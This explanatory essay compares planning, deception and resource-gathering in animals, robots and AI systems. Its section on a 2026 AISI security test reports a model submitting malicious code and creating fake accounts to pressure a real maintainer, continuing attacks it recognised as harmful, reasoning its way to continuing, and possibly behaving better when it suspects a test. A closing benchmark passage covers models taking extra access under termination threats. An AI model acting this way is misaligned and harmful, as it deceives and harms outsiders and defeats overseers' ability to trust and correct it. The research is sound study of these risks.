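Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a *model-free* neural network in 2019, meaning that they gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. It does several rounds of computation before each move, and reward gradually strengthens whatever leads to success. Bush and colleagues trained a version of it to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

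Bush and colleagues looked for plans with *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself. The predicted pushes formed connected routes between boxes and targets. As the network computed, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced routes that were blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

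Activity can predict behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then added activity meaning "never" to squares on the short route and activity for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The network took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of its three layers they altered. Changing the route of a box instead of the player worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the boxes.

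In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of the mechanism in a similar network. They identified 59 *path channels*, grids of activity in which a high value on a square usually means "push this way from here". When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the success rate fell by 41.3%.

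The connections between path channels extend a route by one square in the right direction, so they contain part of a model of how the game works. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to a learned value. In Lind's model, value moves back one step each time the animal goes through the sequence, whereas the network's activity spreads along a route that the network has not yet taken.

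The network's plans do not perfectly match the reward it was trained on. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, but its activity along a route does not reflect the route's length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect the box and target sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take a longer one.

These results show that reward alone can produce planning, so an animal that learned a skill through reward may still plan when it uses that skill. They are weaker evidence that planning tends to emerge in any capable agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four other networks, but all had the same design, one well suited to a grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a differently designed network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn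 to plan.

### How far ahead a language model plans a rhyme

Language models write one piece of text at a time, so they could rhyme without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts improvising, in which the model finds a rhyming word at the end of the line, with planning, in which it chooses the word in advance and writes towards it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a line that ended in "grab it". The model's next line ended in "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity representing "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

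Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They could change the second line's rhyme and the words before it by altering activity at a single position near the end of the first line. They also gave the models second lines that the models had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked them to complete these. The models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words already favoured that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal in such models.

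Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give reason to doubt this. In the largest models of three families, they found information about the coming rhyme in the activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models depended on the activity at the last word of the first line. They may use that word only when they produce the rhyme, in which case altering its activity would change the sound they have to match, not a plan for the next line. This possibility makes part of Maar and colleagues' evidence ambiguous, although it does not explain the result with the first line removed.

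Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They require that activity representing a future word both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. Predicting the word from the activity is not enough, because one can also predict the next output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program does not plan.

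Hanna and Ameisen found planning of this kind over very short distances in the Qwen-3 models. A model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, activity for "accountant" was present before the model wrote "an", and removing such activity made the correct article less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a". In rhyming tasks, the researchers could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme sound about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme did not suit the new sound any better than the original words had. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several words ahead.

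Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from the correct text, even where it would have written something else. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later, as a player's moves do in Sokoban.

### What researchers can test in a network and in a bird

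Researchers can give a network the same problem thousands of times without it remembering any of them. Taufeeque and colleagues used 10,000 moves to test the effects of changing plans, whereas each crow had ten test trials and could learn from every one. Researchers can also find out exactly what a network has experienced, but the ravens arrived with years of experience of people, objects and experiments that Lind had to leave out of the simulations.

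The greatest advantage of studying trained networks is that researchers can change a plan and watch what happens. This matters because most of Ma and Rui's models contained information about a rhyme in a place where they did not use it. The same could be true of a brain. If activity in a crow's brain predicted which tool it would later take, that would not show that the activity guided the choice.

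Unlike Sokoban, the bird experiments test planning for something out of sight. The crows had to choose a tool for an apparatus behind a closed door, while the Sokoban network's input shows every box and target throughout the game. The network also has no appetites that change over time, so it cannot be used to test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

### Emptying the apparatus

Boeckle and colleagues propose removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses a tool. A crow that predicts the consequences should then take the apple, because no tool can bring it meat.

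Lind's model instead predicts that an animal that has seen the apparatus empty will still take the tool at its next opportunity. In the worked example, taking the tool is worth 4 after three trials. Seeing the empty apparatus may reduce the value of the apparatus to 0, but the value of taking the tool can change only after the animal has taken the tool and met the apparatus again.

A stronger version would use two apparatuses, because a crow that saw one destroyed might be too alarmed to pick up a tool. The experimenter would put meat in both the platform and the dispenser, reach into each in turn, and take the meat out of only one. The crow would then choose between a stone and a hook, which had brought it equal amounts of food in training. Learned value would not favor either tool, even if remembering an apparatus made its tool more attractive, because the crow would have just seen both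 apparatuses. A crow that was planning would take the tool for the apparatus that still contained meat.

Each crow should have only one trial, which should end before the crow can use the tool, so that it cannot learn from the result. With 20 crows, guessing would produce 15 or more correct choices only about 2% of the time. If crows completed training at the same rate as in the earlier study, about 45 would have to start for 20 to finish.

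Researchers could give the same test to networks that had learned the tasks from reward alone. They could then repeat the test on an identical copy of each network, erasing whatever activity represented the later use of the tool. If copies of the networks that had passed chose the right tool only half the time, the test would have detected a plan that the networks were using. A crow's success on it would then be much better evidence of planning than any spoon test result so far.

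## When does deception pay, and what does it take?

Unlike memory or planning, deception requires another agent, which has to notice a signal and act on it in a way that helps the deceiver. Suppose two robots in the museum basement share one charging socket, and each flashes a red light when it finds the socket broken. A robot that wants the socket to itself could flash red when the socket works. This would be pointless if the robots never needed to charge at the same time, because their interests would not conflict. It would also be pointless if the other robot ignored red lights, which it would have good reason to do if they had seldom meant a broken socket.

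Deception is therefore useful when interests conflict, when another agent acts on signals, and when those signals are reliable often enough to be worth heeding. The robot that waters the fern needs to remember where the door is even when it is alone in the building, but it has no use for deception there. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication, and that opposing selective forces keep most communication within a species honest.

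### How many lies a signal can survive

Suppose that birds of some species call when they find food. A listener that flies to a true call gains 3 units of food, and one that flies to a false call wastes effort worth 2 units. A listener that stays where it is gains and loses nothing. If p is the share of calls that are false, flying to a call is worth

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p.

A listener's average gain from responding to a call is 2.5 when 10% of calls are false and 0.5 when 50% are. The gain reaches zero at 60%, and above that a listener does better to ignore every call, including the true ones. False calls meant to send rivals the wrong way would then stop working.

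How often a signal can be false before animals should ignore it depends on what they gain or lose by responding. If a bird gains 20 units by fleeing from a real hawk and loses only 1 by abandoning a meal at a false alarm, it should flee as long as fewer than about 95% of alarms are false. A deceiver can therefore give false alarms far more often than false food calls before others stop responding.

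McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, model a population in which animals meet repeatedly in pairs. An animal that helps its partner gives it a benefit b and pays a cost c. *Conditional cooperators* try to help only other cooperators, but by mistake they also help a proportion s of open cheats. *Deceivers* never help, and pay a cost d to hide this. If the trick works with probability q, a cooperator helps a deceiver with probability h = q + s − qs. When x is the share of cooperators and the rest are deceivers, the average payoffs are

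deceiver: bhx − d

cooperator: (b − c)x − ch(1 − x).

Deception does not last if q is fixed at either 0.8 or 0.5, given d = 0.1 and the values McNally and Jackson use in their illustrations (b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2). In a population of only cooperators, each gets 1. If q is 0.8, the first deceiver gets 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16, so deceivers spread until no cooperators remain. Each deceiver then loses 0.1 by deceiving with nobody left to fool, so open cheats, who avoid this loss, replace them. If q is 0.5, the first deceiver gets only 0.8, so deceivers never spread.

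Deception can last if it works less well as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators learn to spot it. McNally and Jackson model the simplest version of this, in which deception's effectiveness, q, falls from 1 to 0 as the share of deceivers rises from 0 to 1.

| Share of deceivers | Chance that a cooperator helps a deceiver | Deceiver's payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
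| 10% | 92% | 1.14 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 36% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With these numbers, the population settles at half deceivers and half cooperators. An open cheat would get only 0.15 in this population, so it could not take over. Everyone, including the deceivers, is much worse off than the cooperators were before deception appeared.

The model assumes that cooperators get better at spotting deceivers but does not explain how. Still, it illustrates that deception, unlike the abilities in the last two sections, depends on others being honest. A nutcracker's memory of its own stores, for example, is just as useful if every other nutcracker has a good memory too.

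### Robots that evolved to mislead

Experiments with robots show how little an agent needs in order to deceive. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved colonies of ten robots that searched an arena for food. The review *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains that the arena also contained poison, which looked the same as food from a distance. Each robot could produce blue light that the others could see with their cameras. A small neural network controlled each robot, linking its sensors directly to its wheels and light. The network had no memory and no information about what other robots could see or might do.

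Floreano and colleagues gave the first robots random connections. They scored each robot on the time it spent near food and near poison, and the better performers passed on their connections, with occasional mutations, to the next generation. They repeated this process 20 times under each set of conditions, with 100 colonies each time, as they describe in the paper's supplement.

The researchers varied how far the robots' interests conflicted. The ten robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best colonies or the best individual robots regardless of colony. Useful signals evolved readily when colony members were genetically similar or when whole colonies competed. When the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals, they evolved to produce light away from the food. These colonies did worse than colonies of the same kind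 whose robots could not signal.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) then studied competition for food more closely in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*. Yong (2009) describes the arena in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. A light-coloured ring at one end marked the food and a darker ring at the other marked the poison. The robots could tell the rings apart only at close range, using downward-pointing sensors. The food ring had room for only eight of the ten robots, so latecomers had to push others out of the way, according to National Geographic.

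At first the robots produced blue light at random. They soon became good at finding food, and as they crowded around it, their random flashing made that end of the arena bluer than the rest. The light showed where the food was, although no robot had evolved to signal it. Robots that went towards blue light found food sooner, so robots that shone beside the food attracted competitors. By the 50th generation, the robots were much less likely to shine near the food than elsewhere.

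The robots never stopped shining completely. Mitri and colleagues found that selection against shining weakened as the light became less informative. Once blue light is a poor guide to food, few robots follow it, and a robot that shines beside its food loses almost nothing. Mutation then keeps producing robots that shine. The population reached a stable state in which the light carried little information and the robots' signalling habits varied widely. This resembles the food calls above, except that here both the signallers and the receivers were evolving.

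In 2011, Mitri, Floreano and Keller reported that signals were more reliable in groups of more closely related robots. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a conflict of interest is enough to produce misleading or secretive behaviour in agents that already signal to one another. They are also much better evidence that deception can arise independently than anything from language models, which learn from human writing about lying. However, the researchers gave the robots lights and cameras, built the arena and wrote the scoring rule. No robot pursued deception as a means to an end, because selection produced the behaviour, as it produced the goose's habit of rolling eggs back to her nest.

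### Records of deception in primates

*Catch me if you can*, a study of wild mice, summarises four levels of deception that the psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished. At the first level, an organism deceives all the time because of how it grows. Beetle daisies, for example, have spots that look like female bee flies, and males looking for a mate pollinate the flowers. At the second level, an organism deceives through a fixed response to a particular trigger, as when a mouse freezes at the smell of a predator. At the third level, an animal has learned that a deceptive action brings a reward, but it does not intend to mislead. Only an animal at the fourth level acts in order to deceive. The robots' behaviour belongs roughly at the second level.

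*Tactical deception* is the use of behaviour from an animal's normal repertoire in a way that leads another animal to misread the situation, to the user's benefit. The term covers any learned trick that has this effect, whatever the animal intends. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten introduced it in the 1980s, asked experts on a wide range of primates for examples, and collected every record they could find. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* recounts a well-known case in which a chimpanzee heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him and moved his lips and face to get rid of his fearful grin before he turned round.

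Observers see an apparent act of deception once and cannot repeat it. A chimpanzee might hide a grin because he expects his rival to take it as weakness, or because turning round with a grin has led to attacks in the past. When researchers can study a behaviour systematically, the simpler explanation sometimes fits better. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) found in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* that low-ranking macaques avoid interference from dominant males by mating at a distance from them, not by choosing places out of their sight. This looks like hiding, but a macaque can do it without taking account of what its superiors can see.

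In 2004, Byrne and the psychologist Nadia Corp reported that, in these records, primates with a larger neocortex deceive more often. This is the best-known evidence that tactical deception requires a capable brain. McNally and Jackson re-examined the link with more recent records and data on 24 species, from lemurs and their relatives to apes. They gave each species one point for each kind of cooperation it showed: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. They also adjusted for relatedness between species and for the number of scientific papers on each, since observers see more deception in species they watch more.

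More cooperative species had more records of deception, as the researchers' model predicts. The relative size of the neocortex no longer had a significant effect, but this doesn't show that it is irrelevant. In the data from free-ranging animals, the estimated effect was still positive (0.83), but its standard error of 0.63 was too large to rule out either a large effect or none. When the researchers added captive animals, the estimate fell to about zero. With only 24 species, it is hard to separate the effects of traits that may well have evolved together.

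McNally and Jackson call their analysis initial support for their idea and warn that almost all the records are anecdotes. The link with the neocortex has the same weakness, because observers may be readier to see cunning in a chimpanzee than in a lemur, and correcting for the number of papers cannot remove that bias. If the link with cooperation is real, though, it suggests that deception is not a product of conflict alone, since animals that never cooperate have nothing to gain from passing as cooperators.

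### Jays that move their food

Experiments with food-storing birds allow much better control. Scrub jays steal from one another's stores, so a jay that hides a worm while another watches has revealed where the worm is. Emery and Clayton reported in 2001 that jays that had hidden food in front of another bird later moved much of it to new places when alone, and that they did so less after hiding food in private.

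Jays that had stolen from other birds' stores moved their own food after another bird had watched them hide it. Jays that had watched other birds hide food, but had never had the chance to steal it, hardly did so. Emery and Clayton suggested that a jay with experience as a thief uses it to anticipate what another bird might do when the jay is the one storing food, which would be a remarkable ability. But the groups were small, and stealing may also change a jay in simpler ways, for instance by making it more wary of other birds near food.

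Moving food after the onlooker has gone is a mild form of deception, because the jay only makes the other bird's information out of date and sends no false signal. Like the robots, it protects its food by reducing the information others have.

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed that jays have simply learned to hide food again if another bird was watching. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, point out that this explanation and that of Clayton and colleagues rely on the same general experience, which probably includes hiding food and losing it to thieves. Clayton and colleagues call the result "perspective taking", while Penn and Povinelli give it no name. Abdai and Miklósi criticise both explanations because nobody has shown how uncontrolled experience would lead a jay to take another's perspective, or worked out the exact course of simple learning that would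 produce the behaviour. They recommend building artificial agents and comparing them directly with animals.

In 2012, Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk built a computer model of a bird that is more inclined to hide food when stressed. Its stress rises when another bird is present and when it fails to find food it has hidden. The simulated bird moves its food in much the same pattern as real jays, although the program contains nothing about what the other bird saw or might do. On this account, jays move their food because they are stressed, not because they are trying to protect it.

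Unlike many simple explanations, the stress explanation is testable. It predicts that stress should make jays hide more food even where theft is not an issue. James Thom and Clayton tested this in 2013 and found no sign of it, although their jays did prefer to move food that another bird had watched them hide. Their result counts strongly against the stress explanation, but not against the learned rule.

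### Ravens and the peephole

An animal that had learned only to react to onlookers should stop reacting when it cannot see any. In a 2016 study, Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues tested whether ten captive ravens behaved this way. The ravens hid food faster when they could see another raven watching than when they were alone. The experimenters then covered the window between two rooms and played sounds of other ravens from the next room. The cover had a peephole, which the ravens had earlier learned to look through. They guarded their food as if another bird were watching when the peephole was open, but not when it was closed.

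The ravens could hear others in both conditions, so the sounds alone cannot explain the difference. They had looked out through the hole but had never lost food to a bird on the other side. Abdai and Miklósi accept that the result is hard to explain unless the ravens had some information about what others might see.

That information was limited. When the ravens chose where to put their food, they did not consider which places a bird at the peephole could see. Bugnyar and colleagues therefore credit them with a minimal rather than a full *theory of mind* (an understanding that others have mental states that guide what they do). Abdai and Miklósi question what use such a limited skill would be, but also suggest why a raven might manage without more. A raven can see about 300 degrees around itself, so another raven in the right place will usually see nearly everything, and working out its exact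 view would add little.

This is the strongest bird evidence that guarding food can depend on more than the sight of a rival. That ability would help with deception, but the evidence doesn't show that the ravens aim to misinform their rivals. A bird that only wanted to avoid being robbed would also have reason to hide food quickly and keep others away from it.

### The chimpanzee that hid stones

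For years, Santino, the dominant male at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, threw stones and pieces of concrete at visitors, often after collecting them hours in advance. Sceptics noted that nobody had recorded how this habit began. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports observations of Santino in 2010, starting with the first visitors of the season.

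Three times, Santino threatened the visitors, standing upright with his hair on end, and each time the guide moved them back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked calmly towards them with two pieces of concrete in his hand. On the way he picked an apple out of the moat and took a bite, and when he was just within range he suddenly threw.

The next day, after two more threats had made the visitors back away, he fetched a heap of hay from indoors, put it on the island close to where visitors stood, and placed projectiles under it. An hour later the group came back and found him sitting beside the hay. He took a projectile from it and threw it without warning. Neither the researchers nor the zookeepers had seen a heap of hay on the island before.

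Over the season, the observers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them under hay, behind logs or behind a rock. Santino made a threat display before seven of eight throws or attempted throws of visible projectiles, but before none of his eight throws of hidden ones. He always hid projectiles when no visitors were in view, so he was preparing for people who were absent.

Osvath and Karvonen conclude that the chimpanzee could predict how visitors would behave, and that he created a new situation by recombining things he remembered. They do not think he needed a theory of mind. He could have learned that people back away when they can see stones or a threatening chimpanzee, without any idea of what those people believe. An account like Lind's, in which objects become valuable through association with reward, could explain why he kept using the hay once it had worked. It explains the first heap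 less well, because hay had not yet helped him throw anything.

The researchers report that 35 of the 46 projectiles were hidden, far more than chance would produce, but the projectiles came from a few hiding places on a few days, so they were not 46 separate decisions. The observers clearly saw only four acts of hiding. All the evidence comes from one chimpanzee in an enclosure, who had an unusual habit of throwing stones. He hurt his hip in the 2011 season and threw no stones, so the pattern could not be confirmed in a second season. The case shows that a chimpanzee can probably prepare a deception in advance, but it is unknown how many would do so.

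### Fake accounts in a security test

Language models can deceive, which is unsurprising because their training data includes a great deal of text about lying. Researchers are more interested in whether a model will deceive someone without being asked to, because that would be evidence for the pursuit claim.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a case by accident while testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 came from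 nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

The case meets all the conditions for useful deception. The maintainer wanted safe code, while the agent was trying to get its own code accepted. Maintainers act on comments from strangers, usually with reason, because most of them are real people who use the software. This maintainer was suspicious, however, and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

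The deception therefore did not help the agent complete the task. It might not have helped even if it had worked, because the maintainer had no connection with the challenge. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to wrongly conclude that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted limits, which may have pushed it towards other approaches. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

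One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation with simulated responses. During a long task, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person and not part of the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

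After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except the newer Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

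These results make an honest mistake unlikely, but they do not establish that the model chose deception as a means, the way the museum robot fetches a key. The edits changed whether the attack was acceptable more than whether it would work. Arghal and colleagues included a control in which the key becomes useless, and there is no equivalent here. A comparable test would make clear to the model that the maintainer's approval could not help with the challenge, then check whether it still created fake accounts. Continuing would suggest a habit of persisting with any available route, while stopping would make the deception look much more like an instrumental subgoal.

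When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for believing otherwise. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which a model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue the task, and they warn that it could make models harder to monitor. McNally and Jackson mention a similar proposal about people by the biologist Robert Trivers, that someone who believes their own false story shows fewer signs of lying. The resemblance may be superficial, since Trivers was explaining an adaptation for fooling others. Järviniemi and colleagues think training that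 favours finishing tasks is the more likely cause in Mythos 5, though they had no access to the details of its training.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures measure attempted attacks rather than deception itself, although the attempts often involved creating a fake identity.

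A low attack rate can have different causes. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the task, whereas the reasoning of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly referred to practical obstacles. The second group might attack more often if attacks were easier, so their low rates may partly reflect a lack of ability.

The models' suspicions make the comparison even harder. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to real networks. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned a possible test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to what people intend. The newer Claude models raised this possibility far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of these models' better behaviour comes from better alignment and how much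 from recognising the test. A low attack rate in such tests can't rule out that a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

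## Do agents gather resources and protect themselves without being told to?

Unlike deception, which requires another agent to deceive, food, money and computing power seem useful even to an agent on its own. Animals gather resources without being told to. *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* (Daw, Beheim and Wascher, 2025) reports that food storage has evolved repeatedly in both vertebrates and invertebrates, which makes it a good example of independent evolution. But many animals don't store food, and the theory of hoarding suggests why.

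### When storing food pays

In 1978 the biologists Malte Andersson and John Krebs published a model of when natural selection favours hoarding. Storing food takes effort, which is wasted if other animals eat the food. Suppose ten birds share a wood, and one of them uses 1 unit of energy to store a nut that will provide 5 units in winter to whichever bird finds it. If all ten are equally likely to find it, each gains 0.5 units on average, but the hoarder has already used 1 unit, so on average it loses 0.5. Because the other birds do better, hoarding dies out.

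Now suppose the hoarder remembers the place and has a 55% chance of finding the nut, while each of the others has a 5% chance. The hoarder gains 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 units and each neighbour 0.25. In general, if the hoarder finds the food with probability h, each other bird finds it with probability q, the food is worth V and storing it costs c, the hoarder does better than its neighbours only when

(h − q)V > c.

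Because c is above zero, h must be greater than q. The food is equally nourishing to every bird, but gathering it makes sense only for a bird that is more likely than the others to recover it.

This condition depends on whom the hoarder competes with. If the nut is worth 20 units, a hoarder with no memory gains 2 − 1 = 1 unit. Its neighbours gain 2 each, but birds in other woods, where nobody stores food, gain nothing. Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, assumed that birds living in groups, such as tits, compete with the whole population. In that model, hoarding can spread without memory or any other special way of recovering food.

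Theft is a harder problem for the theory. Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003), in *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, surveyed the evidence and found that hoarders often have an advantage in finding their own stored food, but that thieves commonly take between 2% and 30% of it per day. Even at 2% a day, only about 13% of a store would be left after 100 days. They suggest that hoarders tolerate this because they also steal from one another, so each recovers some of what it loses. This explanation has to show why animals that steal but never store don't replace the hoarders.

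How an animal protects its food depends on the food. *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (Robin and Jacobs, 2022) describes North American red squirrels that pile conifer cones in one place and defend the pile with rattling calls. The cones keep for years in the cold, wet heap. Eastern gray squirrels live on nuts that sprout within months, and they can't defend a large enough area of trees, so they bury nuts one at a time over a wide area and rely on memory to find them. Siberian chipmunks do both, and captive ones that lost a lot of food from a central store switched to scattering it.

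A hoard also creates dangers because it attracts intruders. Gray squirrels bury their favourite nuts in the open, where thieves are less likely to follow but predators are more of a threat. Gathering resources can therefore conflict with survival, though both are on the usual list of convergent means. The benefits of hoarding can still be large. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels that recovered more of their stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season, although healthier squirrels may simply be better at finding seeds.

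### Counting the futures an agent can choose

A store of food is useful because of what it lets an animal do later. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a general measure of this, called *empowerment*. Roughly, it counts how many different futures an agent can bring about and tell apart. The formula is

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the sequence of actions the agent takes over the next few steps and S is what it senses afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the result reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

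When every action has a predictable result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach. Four reachable results give 2 bits. One gives 0 bits, even if the agent has a hundred actions that lead to it. Unreliable actions lower the number of bits. If each of two buttons lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise, an agent with these buttons has about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons were reliable.

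In the corridor with four rooms whose doors lock for good, a robot at the fork can still end up in any of the four, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. In the hall it has three rooms left, or about 1.58 bits, and inside a room it has 0 bits. The formal measure of power used by Turner and colleagues also ranks the hall above the storeroom, but it requires a probability distribution over goals. Empowerment involves no goals, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. A robot that wanted only empowerment and could wait at the fork would therefore stay there forever, because entering any room would use up its options, while a robot that wanted something in one of the rooms would go in.

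Objects can raise or lower empowerment. On an open grid, an agent that moves one cell per step can reach any of 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box can reduce this to 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push increases it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the agent can't perceive the box, pushing it adds nothing. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, so a dead agent has zero empowerment.

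### Agents that want only options

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes an agent rewarded only for empowerment. The agent could push a cart left or right, with a pole hinged to the top. At each step, it chose the push that led to more control over the pole's angle ten steps later. It balanced the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. The agent has more control when the pole is upright because a few pushes can tip it either way, but once the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does. Later work, such as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), found that such agents also alter their surroundings in ways that give them more control later.

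In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a version of Crafter, a video game in which the player collects materials, makes tools and fights off zombies. They trained one network to carry out many distinct skills from wherever it was, and estimated empowerment at each place by the number of skills it could carry out there. They then rewarded a second network for reaching places where that estimate was high.

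The agents, which were rewarded for having options, gathered wood and saplings, made a crafting table and used it to make tools. They dodged or killed enemies, and early in training they built shelters out of plants and tables. They reached seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

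The gathering is less surprising than it looks, because Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, so an agent with more materials scored higher almost by definition. They left out the agent's health because, if it were included, self-injury might count as a skill. Survival and shelter are better evidence, since the reward included neither. In another experiment, a simulated ant moved to the middle of an arena when the researchers measured its control over everything, including its own joints, and went to a ball when they measured only its control over the ball.

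Seeking options can also be unproductive. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent can get stuck playing with a single object because it can put that object into many different states, much as some people get stuck on computer games.

When several agents each seek control, the outcome depends on how strong they are. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, linked two pendulums with an elastic cord and had each one maximise control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it swung itself upright and held the weaker one down. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents, each trying to keep control of its own heading, and the flock split into two streams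 going in opposite directions.

For all these agents, having options is a final goal. The experiments are good evidence for the usefulness claim, because they show which behaviours keep many futures open in a given environment. They do not show that agents with other goals would behave the same way, which would have to be tested on such agents.

### Seven models with the keys to a computer

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave language models ordinary jobs as administrators of a Linux computer and checked whether they took more than the jobs required. The models could complete each task without extra access, but extra access would have been convenient. For example, a model that set up secure logins might also add a key of its own to get back in later. The categories of such behavior were self-preservation, greater autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and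 concealment.

Seven models each did 400 tasks, in runs of ten. In one condition, the model received a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In another, it received a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A third condition included both messages, and a baseline included neither.

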